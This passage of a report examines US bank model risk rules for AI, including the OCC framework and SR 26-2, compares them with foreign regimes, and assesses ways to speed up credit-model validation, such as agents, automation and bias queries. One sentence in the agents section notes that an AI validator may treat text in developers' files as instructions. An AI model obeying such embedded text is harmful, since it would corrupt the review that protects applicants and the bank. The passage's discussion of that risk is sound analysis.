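The OCC suggests that a bank can rate AI systems by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives them and how much human oversight they have, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors a bank may consider, including impact on customers, reversibility and explainability.

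The framework thus counts harm to customers more directly than SR 26-2 does. However, the OCC describes it as "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI, and points to the principles in SR 26-2 for other AI. If the bank in the earlier example replaced its boosted trees with an AI agent, an examiner could treat the effect on applicants as a reason for a higher rating. The rating of the boosted trees depends on exposure and purpose, even though they make the same kind of decision.

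Neither text requires a bank to address the gap. The OCC writes that the framework creates no expectations for banks and that they don't have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster adds that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, though AI's opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach.

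The framework also guides only the OCC's own examiners, but state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state agencies' umbrella group has published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners.

### The promised request for information

In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December, the request does not seem to have appeared.

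The agencies have sought comment on proposed guidance about how banks manage outside suppliers, according to the Federal Reserve's press release of 13 November 2026, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*. The guidance could affect banks that buy AI models, but this consultation is not the promised request. Until the agencies issue that request, banks and consumer groups have no formal opportunity to argue that the definition of model risk should include harm to applicants.

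### How other countries define the problem

SR 11-7 served as a template for supervisors elsewhere, according to CRA, but their rules have since moved apart:

| Rule | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK, SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024 | Banks' models generally, under five principles |
| ECB, guide to internal models | July 2025 edition | Capital models, with a section on machine learning |
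| Canada, Guideline E-23 | Takes effect in May 2027 | Almost any algorithm that turns data into an output |
| Singapore, guidance on AI risk | Information paper 2024, guidelines proposed November 2025 | Financial firms' use of AI |
| EU AI Act | Credit scoring duties due from 2 December 2027 | AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, among other uses |

Britain and Canada keep machine learning within their general model risk rules. Canada's definition of a model is the widest, and it could include the two-year address rule that probably falls outside SR 26-2. Besides financial loss, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority lists breaches of law and damage to reputation among the possible results of model error, and Canada's banking supervisor counts operational and reputational harm. These are still mostly harms to the bank, but a validator who finds a possible breach of discrimination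 law doesn't have to express it as a financial loss for it to count.

The ECB's guide is narrower, covering only capital models. The ECB wants banks to be able to explain machine-learning models adequately and to show that the models' performance justifies their complexity. This is a stricter test than SR 26-2 sets for whether a complex model is worth having, and the ECB can enforce it under capital law. But the rule protects the bank's solvency, and a capital model could meet it even if the bank wrongly rejected many creditworthy applicants from one group.

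Singapore's approach comes closer to counting harm to the applicant. CRA describes it as built on inventories and materiality assessments, as in the United States, but also on fairness and explainability. A bank there would have a reason to compare the two groups in the example as part of managing AI risk, and would not have to wait for a separate legal review.

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, so AI that assesses whether individuals are creditworthy is "high-risk" whatever the size of the loan portfolio. The duties include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, logging and a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. None of these duties sets a maximum gap between groups. The EU's Council and Parliament set the start date in a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, which CRA expected them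 to adopt formally before August.

The Act also applies to US banks that serve customers in the EU. A bank could treat a $37 million loan model as nearly immaterial in the US but have to meet all the high-risk requirements if it used the same model on applicants in Ireland. CRA suggests that international banks keep a single inventory that records each model's purpose and the people it affects. SR 26-2 calls only for enough information to understand model risk, and its definition of model risk need not cover those people.

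## Can review be made faster without being made weaker?

Banks can change much of the review process without waiting for a regulator, since SR 26-2 leaves the details largely to them. They could involve validators earlier, automate tests, agree in advance how far a model may change, or approve a fairness method once and reuse it. Some bank lobbyists would rather exempt certain AI tools from the process. These ideas address different causes of delay, and few have measured results.

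### Bringing validators in during development

Kurshan and colleagues blame many restarts on feedback that arrives only after developers have finished a model. A validator who saw the plan for a model could object to an input before anyone built the model around it.

In the earlier example, where a difficult fair lending review comes last, a model takes 57 weeks on average to pass all four reviews. If early advice raised the last review's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.8, the average would fall to 35 weeks.

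But advice takes up validators' time. Suppose the team that can validate 50 models a year and receives 44 spends a tenth of its time advising developers. Its capacity falls to 45, and the average time from submission to completion rises from nine weeks to a year. That average ends up shorter than before only if the advice removes at least six validations a year, for instance because fewer files are resubmitted.

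Early involvement can also weaken the validator's challenge. A validator who suggested a way of handling missing incomes will find it awkward to criticise that choice six months later. A bank could ask one validator to advise and another to test the finished model, but that is difficult if only two people understand machine learning. An option that needs fewer staff is to let the early validator list the evidence required and raise objections, but not propose designs. This should still reduce the number of incomplete submissions.

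### Automating tests and documents

A program can retrain a model with the developers' settings, compare the results with those they reported, run stability tests and check the file for missing documents. This cuts manual work and eases the shortage of validators.

McKinsey's 2026 survey of European banks found that validation volumes had risen by more than 10% in a year. McKinsey writes that automation "can" cut validation time by 30 to 50% and development time by 20 to 40%, but it names no bank that achieved these savings and doesn't explain how it arrived at them. It also sells this kind of work. Most percentages in the survey would fit a sample of 28 banks, in which case the 4% that had built dedicated tools for validating generative AI would be a single bank.

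Even if the estimate is right, halving the validation time would put a model into use only about six weeks sooner, as calculated earlier. The effect on a queue could be greater. If automation cut the work per model by 30%, the team in the example could validate 71 models a year instead of 50, and the average time to completion would fall from nine weeks to two. If submissions then grew by 10% a year, the average would be back to nine weeks in about four years.

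Generating documentation automatically carries a less obvious risk. Developers at ING said that writing documentation made them look at a model as a whole. A generated file could satisfy every item on a checklist without anyone having looked at the model that way.

### What AI agents add

*Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* describes a team of agents that checks models built by another team. One agent retrains the chosen model to see whether the results match, and another simulates extreme scenarios. The researchers checked every output by hand, so the experiment can't show how much time a bank would save.

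The time an agent saves is easy to overstate. Suppose a manual validation takes 100 hours, ordinary automation reduces this to 60, and adding an agent reduces it to 55. Compared with the manual process, the agent appears to save 45 hours, but 40 of those come from software that contains no AI. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* therefore proposes comparing agents with an automated process, and crediting them with detecting a fault only if the ordinary tests missed it.

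The paper tries this scoring method on six versions of an invented scorecard with five faults. Ordinary tests report three of the faults, including a programming error that puts a utilisation of exactly 0.8 in the wrong band. They miss a developer's claim that the predictions are acceptable, although one segment had 45 defaults against an expected 20. They also miss that a study of districts leaves out how the districts relate to groups and affect who gets approved. A naive measure gives three out of five to a script that only repeats the ordinary tests' findings.

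A new automatic check of defaults in each segment then catches the false claim about predictions, but a validator must still judge the missing evidence about groups. One invented scorecard is very weak evidence, but it suggests that automation may free validators from arithmetic sooner than from fairness questions.

The paper tests no actual agent. It does give a formula for the hours that one would have to save per validation to pay for itself:

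h* = (C/N + c)/r

C is the fixed cost, N the number of validations, c the running cost of each validation and r the cost of an hour of staff time. With a fixed cost of $100,000, a running cost of $100 per validation and staff at $150 an hour, an agent must save 67 hours per validation to break even if the bank does 10 validations, but only 14 if it does 50. Time spent checking the agent's work counts against the saving.

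Showing that an agent is reliable takes even more evidence. If an agent makes no serious error in 12 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 trials without a serious error. Developers' files can also mislead an agent, which may treat text in them as instructions or accept the developers' claims without checking them.

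Ordinary automation can also fail without anyone noticing. An earlier version of the paper's test suite passed all 41 of its checks even though its comparison never ran the program it was supposed to test. A bank whose automated checks had the same defect would see reviews finish faster and every check pass.

A bank that published validation times and missed faults before and after each change would provide much better evidence than McKinsey's range. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises treating banks' claims of AI adoption skeptically, because there is no clear definition of adoption or way to gauge its return. That advice seems right until a bank publishes such figures.

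### Agreeing limits on retraining

A bank can avoid a full review after each retraining if its validators approve the training procedure and set limits on the result. An invented set for a credit model might look like this:

| Check on the retrained model | Limit |
|---|---|
| Inputs and training settings | No change |
| AUROC on the latest loans with known outcomes | At most 0.01 below the approved version |
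| Applicants whose decision changes | At most 5%, compared with the approved version |
| Adverse impact ratio | At most 0.01 below the approved version |

A model that meets all four limits goes into use, and the bank tells its validators. Any other model goes back for review. The French Banking Federation suggested something similar for capital models.

If the bank compared each monthly version only with the one before, 5% of decisions could change every month, and up to 60% could differ from the approved version after a year. If the AUROC limit were too tight, a change of random seed alone would send some models back for review.

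Limits protect only against problems that someone thought to measure. If the earlier fault in recording unknown incomes affected 2% of applicants, the retrained model could score all of them wrongly and still stay within the limits. The method also suits fraud models better than credit models, because fraud outcomes are known sooner. So far it is supported by reasoning, and there are no results to show that it works.

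### Monitoring that triggers a review

A bank can monitor models continuously and call in validators when a measure crosses a threshold, instead of reviewing every model on a fixed date. McKinsey says banks are moving from periodic to trigger-based validation for lower-tier models. This would free validators from routine reviews of stable, low-risk models and reveal problems sooner than an annual check. Automatic reports would also replace manual ones that Kurshan and colleagues say can take weeks to months.

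False alarms could use up much of the time saved. Suppose a bank checks 20 measures per model every month, and each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. Each model would then produce an average of 2.4 false alarms a year. A bank with 365 models, the average for large banks in Deloitte's survey, would have about 876 to investigate. If it investigated only when the same measure crossed its threshold two months in a row, it would have about nine, assuming errors in different months are independent. It would also find real problems a month later.

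Even continuous monitoring of a credit model can't detect a rise in defaults until borrowers miss payments. A monitor may also raise no alerts because it is measuring the wrong things, so a bank that relies on triggers should still schedule occasional reviews.

### A system that checks and corrects itself

Kurshan, Shen and Chen propose building many of these functions into the system that runs the model. Separate modules around the credit model would check incoming data, explanations, predictions and gaps between groups. These modules could use information that the credit model itself must not see, such as the correlation between its inputs and race. Because the modules are separate, a bank could update a module everywhere it is used when a rule changes, without retraining any credit model. Developers could also run the modules before submitting a model, so they would get some of the feedback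 earlier.

The more ambitious part of the design changes decisions while the model is in use. If the system detects bias in one segment of applicants, it could switch that segment to a second model running in the background or recalibrate the scores. People would confirm these changes at first, and a controller might later choose among several models.

The monitoring half is more convincing. Validators could test a module once and let many models use it, although an error in it would then affect all of them. Switching models creates new work for validators. With three models and five segments, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to assign a model to each segment. The bank would also have to give each rejected applicant reasons based on the model that scored them. If the segments were racial groups, switching models between them would be disparate treatment.

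Kurshan and colleagues present a high-level framework without measurements, and don't claim that it would guarantee compliance. They concede that it needs a large initial investment and can't reach its full potential unless banks also simplify their reviews and committees. Because there is no common standard, they let each bank set its own thresholds according to its appetite for risk. A bank that tolerates wide gaps could therefore have a working system that never flags them.

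### A library of accepted fairness methods

Legal, compliance and validation staff could agree on a few combinations of fairness measure and technique. They would record how developers may use group data, which tests developers must run and how much accuracy they may give up. Each team would then only have to show that its new project meets those conditions, instead of defending its choices from scratch.

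Some experience supports the idea. In the study by Black and colleagues, legal and compliance staff at one firm accepted a design search. Wider acceptance also helped BISG spread. When the CFPB indicated in a white paper that lenders could use it to estimate race, many took this as tacit permission to test for discrimination.

BISG also shows the drawback of having accepted methods. Black and colleagues write that its acceptance gave lenders an incentive not to ask borrowers about their race, even though self-reported data would be more accurate. Drop-one analysis, another accepted method, is now much less useful than it once was. Black and colleagues warn that a fixed list from regulators might have excluded the better methods some firms later tried.

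A bank can revise its own library more easily than a regulator can revise a list. It could give each entry an expiry date and let teams propose alternatives through the ordinary review. Validators would still have to check the result on each model, because an adversary strong enough for one portfolio may be too weak for another. A library also can't help if the bank's lawyers allow only drop-one in it.

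### Asking about bias without seeing race

One lender in the study gives its developers an automatic bias estimator but limits how many times they can run it, because repeated results can reveal applicants' race.

Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, show how. Take a test set of 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants, and an estimator that returns the white approval rate minus the Black one. A developer submits a model, then a second one that makes the same decisions but approves one more person:

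- If that person is white, the gap grows by 1/8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points.
- If that person is Black, it shrinks by 1/2,000, or 0.05 percentage points.

Two queries therefore reveal one person's race. If the model approves only that person, one query is enough. Finding out everyone's race this way takes about as many queries as there are applicants. When one group is much smaller than the other, a more efficient method exists, and the number of queries grows only in proportion to N₀ log(n/N₀), where N₀ is the size of the smaller group and n is the number of applicants.

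A limit on runs thus stops developers from reconstructing the whole dataset, but it can't protect a particular person from a determined colleague. For that, Hamman and colleagues propose adding random noise to the answers. More queries require more noise, and so do smaller groups, so the answers become less exact where the evidence is already thin. (Most lenders hold only estimates of race, so a developer would usually recover an estimate, but the legal worry about using it remains.)

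How much is lost by limiting the number of candidate models depends on the limit. About 60 models were enough in the experiments by Hays and colleagues, and a made-up example gives a similar result. If candidates' true adverse impact ratios follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 10 averages 0.795, the best of 60 averages 0.803 and the best of 150 averages 0.806. In this example, a limit of 60 would lower the best ratio only slightly compared with 150, but a limit of 10 would usually leave the best model below the 0.80 benchmark.

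Other searches need more runs. Drop-one analysis of 50 inputs takes 150 runs if each input is tested with three random seeds to check that the result isn't due to chance, so a strict limit on runs could block even the oldest technique.

A bank could avoid some of this by having developers submit 1,000 models together and telling them only which one is best. That answer contains at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), as much as ten yes-or-no answers. The bank could still compare all 1,000 models while revealing little about anyone's race, but developers wouldn't learn why the chosen model was better.

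### Should some AI be exempt?

In its October 2025 submission to the White House, the Bank Policy Institute asked the agencies to narrow SR 11-7. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*, the institute wanted low-risk and advisory AI tools excluded from automatic coverage, adaptive controls for generative and agentic AI, and supervision based on outcomes instead of procedural checklists. Its tone had changed since the Bank Policy Institute (2021) told the agencies that AI was "a technology like any other", with risks that could be managed.

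Other banking groups put more trust in the existing principles. The American Bankers Association told the same White House office that current standards already address AI risks, including model governance and fair lending, according to FindKnowDo's *Bankers Urge Principles-Based Approach to AI Regulation; Preemption of State Law*. That is also a convenient argument against new rules. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* says existing frameworks may be the "right starting point for AI" if they adapt to models that change continuously.

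A model risk leader at Citi has proposed that banks formally classify generative AI systems as models and validate them before use, according to the Risk.net article *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* He says he based the proposal on testing, but the results are not public. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) shows how existing validation categories might cover these systems. It puts the choice of prompts under conceptual soundness and unsuitable language under outcomes analysis.

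Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, takes a middle position and favours lighter oversight for low-risk uses, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman*. SR 26-2 partly met the institute's request by excluding generative and agentic AI, but it still covers boosted-tree credit models.

An exemption for low-risk tools could indirectly speed up the review of lending models. If validators no longer had to review a program that drafts emails, they could start sooner on a credit-scoring model, unless the bank responded by cutting the team. The risk is that a bank could wrongly exempt a tool as advisory. If loan officers almost always follow a tool's recommendations to reject applicants, the tool is making those decisions in practice.

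The widest exemption would keep AI under the guidance only when it feeds capital or liquidity calculations, so a credit model used solely to approve personal loans would be exempt. This would remove some obstacles to fairness techniques, because developers would no longer have to persuade the model risk team, which often resists these techniques. One engineer told Black and colleagues that model risk staff, who may want as little loss of performance as possible, had to "hash it out" with fair lending staff.

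But business managers would still decide whether to accept a costlier model, and lawyers would still worry about group data in training. Less oversight also doesn't seem to produce more fairness work. Black and colleagues found that firms outside fair lending law did not reliably do the testing that regulated lenders treat as a minimum. One participant saw no regular bias testing in insurance and thought insurers would do it only if required to.

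The exemption would also remove the people best placed to notice when a technique fails, for instance when it narrows the gap by making bad predictions for one group. Fair lending staff could look for such faults, but they would need the validators' skills and access to the model.
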